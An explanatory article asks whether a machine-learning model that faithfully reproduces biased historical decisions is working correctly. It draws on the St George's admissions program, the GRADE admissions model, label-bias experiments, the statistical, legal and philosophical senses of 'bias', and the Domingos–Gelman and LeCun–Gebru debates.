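# Whether a Machine-Learning Model That Reproduces Biased Data Is Working Correctly

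## The question, and an admissions program that copied its examiners

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer. The examples are often records of past human decisions, such as which applicants a college admitted or which borrowers a bank approved. If those decisions were unfair to some group, a model that closely matches them will tend to be unfair to that group too. People who build and study these models disagree about whether such a model is working correctly.

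The problem is older than most machine learning now in use. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. He was an admissions assessor and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates, then wrote rules to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would remove inconsistencies between assessors. Much depended on this first screening, because about three-quarters of applicants never got an interview and about 70% of those who did received an offer.

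*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, described what followed. Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. (IEEE Spectrum instead reports that the program and panel agreed in 90–95% of cases, which is a different statistic, because correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

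Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out by chance. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls passing an open door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator using the program. At Collier's request, the administrator entered an applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When the administrator entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Applicants with low scores got interviews, so the change was enough to turn an invitation into a rejection. Collier adds that a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

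Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The editorial reported that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name and deducted an average of three points from women. Together, these penalties equal the 18-point gap that Collier saw on the screen. Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, includes a minister's statement that the school accepted the allegations as proven.

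The editorial also stressed that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". ("Bias" here means unfair treatment of a group; statisticians also use the word for any systematic error.) *Incident 43* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classes the same program as a "specification" failure, meaning that its behavior did not match what its designer or operator truly intended. Both descriptions are partly right, because Franglen succeeded in mimicking the assessors, as he had set out to do, but did not get the fairer process he had hoped would result.

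### How a model learns from a record

St George's has since become a stock example in debates about machine learning. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes the school as having "trained" an algorithm, but Franglen did the fitting by hand. He wrote rules, compared the scores with the panel's, and then changed the rules, which is the step that machine learning automates.

In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning at issue here, the builder starts with a set of examples. Each example has features, which are facts about the case, and a label, which is the recorded answer. A computer then searches for the rule that best predicts the labels from the features.

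*GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a model that predicts whether the computer science PhD committee at the University of Texas at Austin will admit an applicant. The model learned from 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. Waters and Miikkulainen turned each application into a list of 427 numbers covering grades, test scores, previous universities, research interests and the wording of recommendation letters. They labeled it +1 if the committee had admitted the applicant and −1 if not.

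The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of admission. Training consists of choosing the weights, and for that the computer needs a measure of how badly any given set of weights fits the labels. This measure is the loss. The simplest version, which McGill University's *Empirical Risk Minimization*, a set of course notes, uses as its example, is 0 when a prediction matches the label and 1 when it does not, so that the average loss is just the share of mismatches. GRADE uses a smoother version:

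loss on one file = log(1 + e^(−y·s))

Here y is the label and s is the weighted sum. The loss on a file is about 0.11 if the model gives a 90% probability to the committee's actual decision, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. The computer picks the weights that minimize the total loss plus a penalty on large weights, and this penalty left only 58 of the 427 numbers in use.

The formula does not measure whether the committee was right. The target is what the user wants to know or decide, which might be who will make a good researcher, but y records only whom the committee admitted. If the committee rejected strong applicants for a bad reason, and the features partly reflect that reason, then weights that predict rejection for similar applicants will have a lower loss than weights that predict admission.

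A model could also get a low loss by memorizing its examples, which would make it useless on new ones. Builders therefore keep some examples out of training and test the model on those. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a paper on discrimination law and prediction, illustrates this precaution with Netflix's public contest to build the most accurate prediction model. Netflix kept its test data secret so that teams couldn't try one model after another until one happened to fit the quirks of that dataset.

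Waters and Miikkulainen tested GRADE on the next year's 588 applicants, and its predictions matched the committee's decisions 87.1% of the time. They acknowledge that this figure means little by itself, since rejecting everybody would have matched 84.4%. They put more weight on the model's ability to identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections. They count a prediction as correct if it agrees with the committee's decision, and a rejection as false if the committee admitted the applicant.

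### What a held-out test cannot detect

A held-out test reveals memorization and poor fitting, but not a fault present throughout the record, because the same people produced the training and test labels in the same way.

Suppose a committee reviewed 100 held-out files, rejecting ten qualified women because they were women and judging the other 90 applicants correctly. Model A reproduces every recorded decision. Model B admits the ten women and otherwise agrees with the record. A is 100% accurate and B is 90% accurate when measured against the recorded decisions, but the figures are reversed when measured against the correct decisions. A builder who has only the record will pick A, and more files from the same committee will only make that choice look safer.

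Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, ran an experiment on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then corrupted a copy of the scores by raising men's and lowering women's by an average amount that they varied from 0 to 2.5 points. Some of their models used the full text of the applications, converted into numbers by standard software. Others used only a rubric of 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. The researchers trained both kinds on the corrupted scores and tested them on applications outside the training set.

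The full-text models had the smaller error when measured against the corrupted scores, but the rubric models were the most accurate when measured against the original ones. When b reached 2.5, the full-text model ranked practically no women in the top fifth of applicants, although the researchers had left gender out of its inputs. The bias is artificial, and the officers' original scores may also have faults. But the result only requires that the corrupted scores be further from the truth than the original ones, and the researchers knew they were because they had added the bias themselves.

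Bias from real people has the same effect. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses a dataset in which annotators guessed whether students would pass an exam, after priming had biased them against male students. The dataset also has the actual exam results. The rival methods looked better than the paper's own method when scored against the annotators' guesses, but did worse when scored against the exam results.

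Adding a fairness measure to the test doesn't help much either. Many such measures compare error rates between groups, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that they take the labels in the test set as true. Papers on these measures commonly concede that labels might be biased but rarely check. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) illustrates how misleading this can be, using models that mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object. When the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups seemed to narrow from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels. Measured against clean labels, it widened from 5.5% to 17.0%.

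Collier needed no labels at all. He had the administrator change the sex and race on a single file, and the score moved. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment, and Isley and colleagues use a version of it, in which they compare a model's scores for a male-presenting and a female-presenting copy of the same application. They also work out how large the gap between the copies should be for a model that fits the corrupted scores perfectly:

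gap = gap without the added bias + 2b × d

Here d is how far the swap shifts the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. For the full-text models d was 0.91, so the models reproduced nearly all of the added bias. At b = 2.5, the second term is about 4.6 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17.

This kind of test assumes that sex and race ought to make no difference, a premise that no admissions record contains. It can also miss bias. When Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar cues from text, a model given a random man and a random woman could still tell which was which about 81% of the time. A model that uses only the stripped text will always pass the swap test, because the cues to be swapped are gone, but it may still mark women down.

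Waters and Miikkulainen ran into the same difficulty when they gave GRADE applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model assigned all three zero weight, and they concluded that the department based its admissions decisions on academic merit. That conclusion was hasty, because a model can leave race out and still rely on something correlated with it, as *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* warns. One of GRADE's heaviest weights was on the applicant's previous university.

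### Procedure, model and deployed system

People disagree about "correct" partly because they apply the word to different things. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* separates the "trainer" (the procedure that produces a model) from the "screener" (the model that scores people). A full account also needs to include the deployed system, which is the model plus the rules and people that turn its scores into decisions.

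A training procedure is correct in a narrow sense if its code finds the weights that minimize the loss on the data it receives. But the procedure also includes human choices about which cases to collect and which outcome to predict. The paper's example is police hiring. Even with flawless code, a department that chooses arrests as the outcome will end up with officers who are good at making arrests, even if it also wanted officers who get on well with the neighborhood.

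A trained model's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the patterns in its training data. Its accuracy is the share of its outputs that match some reference answer, so anyone reporting accuracy has to name the reference. St George's checked its program against the panel's gradings, and the program did well by that measure.

A deployed system can go right or wrong separately from its model. At St George's, the score decided who got an interview. At Texas, GRADE sorted the 588 files into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Only the possible admissions needed a full review, though a faculty member still checked each of the other files. The university later told The Register, a technology news site, that GRADE had never decided whom to admit or reject, and that the department stopped using it in early 2020.

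Deployment can also affect the test. The Texas committee did not see GRADE's scores in the 2012 trial but did see them in 2013, so the 87.1% match is with decisions the model could have influenced. The department also expected to use each new year's decisions as further training data.

Colleges still build systems this way. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* that Virginia Tech has trained an AI model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, and that the model now replaces one of the two people who used to score each essay. If its score differs from the remaining reader's by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reviews the essay. Virginia Tech (2025) says that its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, and that people make all the final decisions. This design is far more cautious than the one at St George's, but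 if the model had learned a prejudice that the reader shares, the two would agree and no second person would review the essay.

The hard case is a model whose code has no bugs, whose training went as planned, and which faithfully reproduces a record of unfair decisions. Some say it is working correctly, because a model's job is to match its data and any fault lies in the data or in the decision to use them. Others say it is faulty, because it does not deliver what the people who commissioned it needed, such as a fair choice of applicants. A third view is that "correct" is the wrong word for a trained model, and that it is more sensible to ask whether the model is good enough for a particular use.

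## What "bias" means in statistics and in politics

The word "bias" causes as much confusion in this dispute as "correct" does. The *British Medical Journal*'s view that the St George's program added no bias of its own doesn't conflict with the Commission for Racial Equality's finding of discrimination, because the editorial compared the program with the panel it copied, while the commission compared the school's treatment of applicants with what the law required. The word has several other meanings too, and an argument can seem sound only because it switches from one meaning to another.

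### The statistical senses

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, which is a rule for turning data into a guess about an unknown quantity. Taking the average of a sample is one such rule. An estimator's bias is the gap between the guess it would give on average, over many repeated samples, and the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

E stands for "expected value", that long-run average. A single guess from an unbiased estimator may be far off, but over many guesses the errors in each direction cancel out. Edenberg and Wood (2023) report in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* that computer scientists often use this formula to define fairness, even though it ignores any bias in the underlying data.

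Suppose a firm pays women £27,000 and men £30,000 for the same work, and discrimination is the only reason for the difference. A researcher draws random samples of the women and averages the pay in each. Over many samples, these averages will have a mean of £27,000. The sample average therefore has a bias of zero as an estimate of what the firm pays women, but the same average has a bias of −£3,000 as an estimate of what the firm would pay them if it treated them like the men.

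A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has a statistical bias of +2 degrees, but it is not biased in the political sense, because its error is the same for everyone and so is not unfair to any social group.

Statisticians sometimes accept bias on purpose. An estimator's variance measures how widely its guesses scatter around their own average, and the two kinds of error add up:

average squared error = bias² + variance

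(Predictions of individual outcomes have a further error term, for randomness that no method can remove.) An unbiased method with a variance of 25 has an average squared error of 25. A method with a bias of 2 and a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 13, so its guesses are usually closer to the truth. This is the bias-variance trade-off. GRADE, the Texas admissions model, makes this trade by penalizing large weights, so it fits its training examples slightly worse but is less sensitive to their quirks. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, caution that a badly chosen bias can cause more error than it removes, and that a method with equally low variance and less bias would generally be the better choice if one became available. (Gabriella Waters is not the Waters who worked on GRADE.)

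Inductive bias is a different idea, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as any basis for choosing one generalization over another apart from consistency with the training examples. Suppose every rejected applicant in a record had both low grades and a foreign degree, and no admitted applicant had either. "Reject low grades" and "reject foreign degrees" both fit the record perfectly, but they give different results for an applicant with high grades and a foreign degree. The learning program needs another basis for choosing between them, such as a built-in preference for simple rules or for certain features. A program with no inductive bias could not make a prediction about anyone who was not in its training data.

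Sampling bias occurs when the examples do not represent the population the results will be applied to. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys to help a city decide which roads to repair. Wealthier neighborhoods had more smartphones, so the app collected more reports from them. Collecting more data can correct sampling bias if the new data come from the underrepresented places. It would not help a college that has a complete record of its own unfair decisions, because that record has no sampling bias. Label bias is a separate fault, in which errors in the recorded answers fall more heavily on one group.

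### The societal and legal senses

When members of the public complain of biased algorithms, they usually mean bias in the political sense. Edenberg and Wood interpret such complaints as calls to end prejudice and injustice, made in light of a long history of racism, sexism and similar wrongs. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined this sense in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which Stinson quotes. They say a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on "grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Applying this definition requires judging which grounds are reasonable, and data alone can't settle that. Unlike the statistical definition, it doesn't mention estimates or true values.

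American discrimination law has two main categories, which Edenberg and Wood apply to algorithms. Disparate treatment covers an algorithm that explicitly considers a protected attribute, such as race or sex, or that someone intends to use to classify people by one. Disparate impact covers an algorithm that disproportionately affects a protected group without a business justification. The St George's program, which took points off for a non-European name, resembles the first. (British law applied there, and it has its own categories.)

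A case in Toronto shows how a group can lose out without anyone intending it. According to Stinson, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, then fell behind in hiring teachers, so classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson also calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Sorting names alphabetically doesn't estimate anything, so it has no statistical bias to correct, and the software could have sorted every name correctly.

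Some societal harms involve no decision about anyone. Edenberg and Wood cite Kate Crawford's distinction between allocative and representational harms. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds resources or opportunities from people because of their group, for example by rejecting their applications. It causes representational harm when it reinforces a group's low standing, for example through stereotypes. Representational harms are harder to measure because they are diffuse and build up over a long time.

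### Attempts at a common definition

Friedman and Nissenbaum set the statistical sense aside and sorted moral bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who design a system, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a screen too small to show all the options, or from a clumsy attempt to formalize an ambiguous concept. Emergent bias appears in use, often because the users differ from those the designers had in mind, as when a system gives written instructions to people who can't read.

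The bias at St George's was pre-existing, since the panel had it first. Other cases are harder to classify. Stinson points out that Street Bump fits all three categories, because phones were already unevenly distributed, the app depended on a particular technology, and its designers misjudged who would use it. Stinson therefore separates where a bias is located in a system from who is responsible for it. A faulty dataset does not prove that the people who collected it were careless, and well-meaning programmers can still build a biased model.

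This taxonomy helps trace a bias to its source, but it doesn't determine whether a model that passes on a pre-existing bias is malfunctioning, because a flawless copying process and a broken one can both pass it on. Nissenbaum has since become wary of the project, according to Edenberg and Wood, and has called attempts to "solve bias" a "seductive diversion" from asking whether to build or use the systems at all.

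Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may match driving there perfectly and still be biased by the standard of driving across the United States. In the figures Danks and London used, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population, but whether either deviation is a moral bias depends on a moral baseline and on facts about how people enter the profession.

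On this definition, one bias can offset another. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that helps to allocate healthcare and so influences the future health of the population. Its designers might deliberately make it statistically biased by training it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the one that exists. Similarly, if St George's had canceled the penalties for women and for non-European names, its program would have become a systematically worse predictor of the panel's gradings but a fairer way to choose whom to interview.

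Sometimes no choice is unbiased by every standard. Suppose sex carries statistical information about an outcome but the law forbids its use. A model that uses it breaks a legal standard, and one that ignores it may lose accuracy. Danks and London conclude that "unbiased" has no clear meaning in such a case, because the word suggests a goal that nobody can reach. They leave open the harder question of whether a model may use sex as a proxy for a correlated trait that would be an acceptable basis for a decision but that nobody can measure.

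Critics have raised two objections to the definition. Waters and Honenberger say it is too broad, since any crime deviates from the standard of lawful behavior, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from the standard for making the team, but nobody would call either a bias. Edenberg and Wood object to its political effect. If every deviation is a bias, bias can never be eliminated, and opponents of reform can dismiss a demand for unbiased algorithms as logically impossible to meet. The second objection doesn't show that the definition is wrong, but it is a good reason to use "unjust" instead of "biased" when describing an injustice. Edenberg and Wood admit that people will argue about justice too, though they think there is wide agreement on clear cases such as racial discrimination.

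The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a narrower account in *Bias* (2022). He summarizes it in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023) as the view that paradigmatic cases of bias involve "systematic departures from genuine norms". A norm is a standard that someone or something ought to meet. "Systematic" rules out random mistakes. "Genuine" rules out norms that are merely conventional or statistical, as Kishore (2024) explains in a review of *Bias*. Kishore's example is an Uber driver who cancels every request from a Black woman. The cancellations are systematic, and they violate a genuine moral norm against discrimination.

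Kelly also recognizes a neutral sense of the word, as in "a biased coin", and connects the two senses through symmetry, since bias usually breaks the symmetry of treating like cases alike. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that we need not posit a neutral sense. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes a rival approach that treats the neutral sense as basic and defines a bias as whatever guides a choice among conclusions that the evidence leaves open. For example, people see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps or hollows because the human visual system works on the assumption that light comes from above. A bias in this sense also guides the step from "this applicant is a woman" to "she is unsuited to mathematics", whether a person or a program takes it. The approach explains why prejudice and inductive bias share a name, but it needs an additional theory to distinguish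 harmful biases from useful ones.

Mistakes that are systematic but fair are a problem for Kelly's account. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who always misapplies one rule, equally to both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. The thermometer is a similar case. Kelly replies that he aims to capture what matters most about bias, so his account may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

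Waters and Honenberger apply the symmetry idea to AI and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Many such violations are harmless or necessary. For example, a model should treat the sexes differently by linking prostate cancer to men and not to women. They argue that a bias is unacceptable only if it makes the model represent something less accurately, leads to an unfair distribution, or breaks a valid rule of reasoning. They do not offer these conditions as a mechanical test, because an inaccuracy or even an unfairness may sometimes be tolerable.

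This scheme is particularly useful for a model that copies its data. The St George's program was a reasonably accurate representation of its panel by the first test, but an unfair way to hand out interviews by the second. Waters and Honenberger recommend keeping a bias that accurately represents the world but preventing it from having unfair effects on decisions. Their definition depends heavily on which symmetries count as "contextually relevant". GRADE treated applicants with strong and weak records differently, and St George's treated men and women differently. Both broke a symmetry, and explaining why only the second mattered requires a view about what admissions are for.

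### Two arguments that change the meaning of "bias"

A common defense of algorithms, as Stinson reports it, holds that algorithms are mathematics and mathematics is objective, so algorithms are morally neutral. (The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has used the phrase "mathematically incapable of bias" in this debate.) Applied to decisions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The mathematics that produced the model is unbiased.
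2. The model's decisions follow from that mathematics.
3. Therefore, the decisions are unbiased.

In line 1, "unbiased" means that the procedure has no systematic error in estimating the labels, but in line 3 it means that the decisions treat no group unjustly. Even the first claim is often false, since a penalty like GRADE's introduces statistical bias on purpose. The conclusion still doesn't follow if a defender appeals instead to the fact that mathematics can't be prejudiced, because decisions about people can be unjust. Stinson finds a similar shift in the word "algorithm", which can mean a piece of pure mathematics, a set of rules for a particular task, or a whole automated system in use. A hiring system can be biased even though "2 + 2 = 4" is not.

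The argument also needs the premise that the quantity the model estimates is a fair basis for the decision. The estimate must also be unbiased for each group separately, because overestimates for men can cancel out underestimates for women and leave an average error of zero. With these additions the argument is reasonable, apart from random errors. At St George's the premise about fairness was false. The program estimated how the panel would grade an applicant, and those grades were an unfair basis for choosing whom to interview.

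The opposite mistake starts from a difference between groups:

1. The model's outputs differ between groups, so the model is biased.
2. A biased model is systematically in error.
3. Therefore, the model is in error.

Here the meaning of "biased" shifts between lines 1 and 2, from unequal outputs to outputs that depart from the truth. The prostate cancer model is biased in the first sense but may still be accurate. The missing premise is that *the true values do not differ between the groups in the way the outputs do*. Comparing the average scores of men and women can't establish this, because the two groups of applicants might have different qualifications. Collier's test at St George's could, because it changed only the applicant's sex and race, so a difference in merit couldn't explain the gap in scores.

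Anyone making the repaired argument still has to say what the model gets wrong, because the same gap may have been an accurate prediction of the panel's gradings.

Some people who point to unequal outputs mean that the model is unjust, whether or not it is inaccurate. That conclusion needs a different premise, that the difference deprives people of something without good reason. Stinson once supervised an exam for the last alphabetical section of a huge mathematics course. All but one of the roughly 80 students in the hall whose surnames began with Z were Asian. The hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others, so nobody lost anything. Alphabetical order also separated people by ethnicity in Toronto, but there the children at the end of the alphabet lost two weeks of school.

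### Whether naming the norm settles the dispute

Both repairs require the speaker to name a standard, and Kelly recommends this, as do Danks and London. Naming the standard completely resolves some disagreements. The editorial and the commission no longer contradict each other once it is clear that the editorial's standard is the panel's gradings and the commission's is the Race Relations Act.

Other disagreements remain because people can accept that bias is a departure from a genuine norm and still disagree about which norms are genuine. An example in the Notre Dame review bears directly on machine learning. People once had good evidence that the sun goes around the earth, and believed it. On Kelly's account, such beliefs are biased even though they fit the misleading evidence, because they depart from a norm of truth or accuracy. The reviewer thinks this is obviously wrong. In the reviewer's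 opinion, truth is the aim of belief, but the norm people must follow is to fit their beliefs to their evidence, and those who do so are not biased even when they are mistaken.

A model that learns from a committee's unfair rejections and reproduces them all has followed the evidence norm but broken the truth norm, if the labels are its evidence. The model would be biased on Kelly's view but not on the reviewer's, though both accept that bias is a matter of breaking norms. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly goes further and argues that people can count as biased because of their social environment even if their own thinking is faultless. Johnson draws a similar conclusion about an imaginary evaluator, Dr. R, who judges applicants only by their test scores and never learns their sex. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Dr. R's method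 may still be biased against women.

But the evidence norm is a weaker defense of a model than of a person. People in the past had no better evidence about the sun. The builders of a model often know things that are not in its training data, such as how the committee worked or what happens when someone changes the sex listed on a file. If they know that the rejections were unfair and train on them anyway, the model fits its labels, but the builders have ignored part of their evidence. So whether the norm has been met depends on whether it applies only to the model or also to its builders.

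Kelly's theory also helps explain why these arguments become heated. On Johnson's reading, accusing someone of bias means saying that they have broken what the accuser regards as the correct standard. People judge both themselves and others by their own standards, and they usually find that they pass and that others are biased. An engineer who cares about predictive error and a rejected applicant who cares about equal treatment can each find the other's position biased, and more information about the model's outputs won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

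Agreeing that a model is biased would not settle whether it is working correctly. A historian might train a model on the old St George's gradings to find out how much the panel had marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The historian would need the model to reproduce those penalties. But an admissions office could use the same model and repeat the discrimination.

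## The view that a faithful model is correct

Some people call the model correct for both the historian and the admissions office because both could run the same model and get the same outputs. They argue that it predicts what the panel would have done, which is all it could learn from its training data, and that any injustice comes from the panel or from whoever acts on the predictions. Some of them add that nobody should alter the outputs, while others accept that a correct model can be the wrong one to use.

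### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of when a rule that fits its examples will also work on new cases. Its basic method is empirical risk minimization, which means choosing, from a fixed set of candidate rules, the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, derives the following guarantee for this method, which holds with high probability:

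error of the learned rule ≤ error of the best rule in the set + 2ε

A rule's error is the probability that its answer on a new case differs from that case's label. ε is the largest gap to expect between any candidate rule's error rate on the training examples and its error rate on new cases, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 examples, a standard formula puts ε at about 0.023 with 95% confidence. If the best of those rules would disagree with an admissions committee on 10% of new files, the learned rule will disagree on at most 14.6%.

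The training examples and the new cases must be independent draws from one unchanging source, so the guarantee no longer holds if the committee's habits or the pool of applicants change. The set of candidate rules must also be limited enough that training errors are a reliable guide to all of them at once, a property called uniform convergence. Sterkenburg leaves aside the practical problem of finding the rule with the fewest training errors. The mathematics does not, however, require the labels to be true.

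*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) explains that cases with the same features can have different labels, either because some labels are wrong or because the features leave something out. For learning, it doesn't matter which, because the best prediction depends only on the probability of each label given the features. Suppose a committee rejected seven of every ten women with a certain kind of file, either because it was prejudiced or because those seven had weaknesses that the features don't capture. In both cases, the best predictor of the labels rejects every woman with that kind of file.

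A strong argument for calling the faithful model correct is that if a prejudiced committee and a fair one leave identical records, no training method can tell them apart from the records alone. Someone who knows about the prejudice has to add that knowledge, by correcting the labels or choosing a different target. If nobody does, the omission doesn't seem to be a fault in the model.

Engineers are used to some wrong labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of people who accidentally mark a good email as spam. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a good email still has a 90% chance of the right label, so the best predictor of the labels is also the best predictor of the truth. Prejudice is more damaging because its errors are concentrated in the same kind of case. If all the women with that kind of file were qualified, seven in ten of their labels are wrong, and the best predictor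 of the labels is wrong about every one of these women.

The guarantee is also weak evidence about any particular model. Before anyone has drawn the training sample, it describes how the procedure will probably perform, and Sterkenburg warns that judging one trained model by it takes a further step of reasoning. The guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If women are 5% of applicants, a rule could disagree with the committee about every one of them and add only five percentage points to its overall error. A builder who wants to call a model faithful therefore has to test it on each group separately.

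### Domingos and Gelman on "debiasing"

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, argued for leaving outputs alone in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), an opinion piece for The Spectator. He grants that data and data scientists can be biased, but says learning algorithms are just complex formulas that contain no knowledge of race or gender and can no more be prejudiced than y = ax + b. He therefore argues that "debiasing" them means adding bias in favor of particular groups, which makes them worse at their task. For example, a credit-card company might have to turn away better-qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of men and women, and a parole board might release more dangerous prisoners to equalize the numbers by race.

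There is evidence that such interventions can do harm. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and Feller, 2017) studied algorithms for deciding which defendants to release before trial. It found that satisfying several definitions of fairness meant holding defendants of different races to different risk thresholds, and that in data from Broward County, Florida, doing so could greatly reduce public safety. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood and Coots, 2023) reports that common fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalized people and can leave every group worse off.

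These findings are a good reason not to equalize outputs mechanically, but they don't show that existing scores are right. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) favors choosing an acceptable level of risk and releasing everyone whose estimated risk falls below it. It also warns that models trained to predict arrests or convictions can systematically overstate the risk that members of minorities will reoffend. If the model is meant to predict crime, correcting that error would improve its performance. In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, the rubric models likewise looked worse only when compared with the corrupted scores. So whether debiasing harms performance, as Domingos claims, depends on what the debiasing changes and which reference answers the tester uses.

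Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied to Domingos in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*. Gelman's main objection is that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Suppose x is a manager's rating that puts women five points too low, and the formula is 2x + 10. Every woman's result will be ten points too low, even though the formula treats all ratings alike. Someone who knew the size of the bias could correct x first. Gelman admits that people rarely know it exactly, but sees no reason why an imperfect correction couldn't reduce the bias.

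Training chooses the numbers a and b to fit the labels, so they can be biased as well. Let x be 1 for an applicant with a non-European name and 0 for anyone else. If the labels are the St George's gradings, a will be the penalty that best reproduces the panel's treatment of such names, so the fitted formula will contain a prejudice that the bare formula does not.

Gelman agrees with Domingos that bias is relative to a model and a situation, so the same score might favor a group in one setting and count against it in another. He also agrees that debiasing can make things worse, because every correction is another input that could be biased. But he rejects Domingos's confidence that existing algorithms for decisions such as credit and parole are unbiased to begin with, since people chose their structure and inputs. If both the original model and the correction can be wrong, neither should be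 the default without evidence.

*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) argues against the slogan "algorithms cannot be biased." Many AI researchers also believe that people are algorithms, and the two beliefs together imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. The paper replaces the slogan with a more modest claim, that general learning algorithms have no societal bias before they encounter data. This is plausible for many training procedures, although a designer can build in assumptions that favor one group. But the claim does not cover trained models, which are the only ones that score applicants.

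Daniel Miessler, who writes about security and technology, emphasizes truth more than mathematics. In *It's Not Bias When Artificial Intelligence Tells Us Something True and Uncomfortable*, he imagines an algorithm that recommends a skin-whitening product to a woman in Shanghai. The recommendation could suit her well, even though people in San Francisco might call it biased. Miessler argues that algorithms are "only biased if they fail to represent reality", and that companies will be tempted to call an unwelcome truth a malfunction. He is less strict than Domingos about leaving outputs alone. He thinks it may be acceptable to change offensive results as a "product decision", though he expects companies that do this often to face fierce competition from those that don't.

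Under Miessler's test, whether a faithful model of the St George's data is correct depends on what the model is for. A model trained on the panel's record represents reality if it is meant to describe the panel, but not if it is meant to show which applicants deserved an interview. Miessler has in mind data that accurately describe what the user cares about, and the hard case in this dispute involves data that don't.

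### LeCun and Gebru on whether the fault lies in the data

*PULSE* (2020) describes a program by Sachit Menon and colleagues at Duke University that turns low-resolution faces into sharp ones. The program searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate for one that shrinks back to the blurry original. When someone gave PULSE a blurry photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face, which started a famous argument about where to place the blame. Menon and colleagues define a correct output as one that matches the low-resolution input when shrunk, so by their definition the white man's face is correct as long as it shrinks to the same pixels.

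Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the PULSE model's bias on its training data. In tweets collected in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020, The Gradient), he wrote that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased" and that PULSE had learned from pictures of mainly white people. He said that if the same system were trained on faces from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

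LeCun replied that he had been talking about this particular system and had never said that data were the only cause. He listed five sources of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people deploy the model. He still thought that data had become the main source, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design them by hand. Other researchers objected that this placed too little responsibility on designers, and they objected especially to his added comment that bias was more a concern for engineers deploying products than for researchers.

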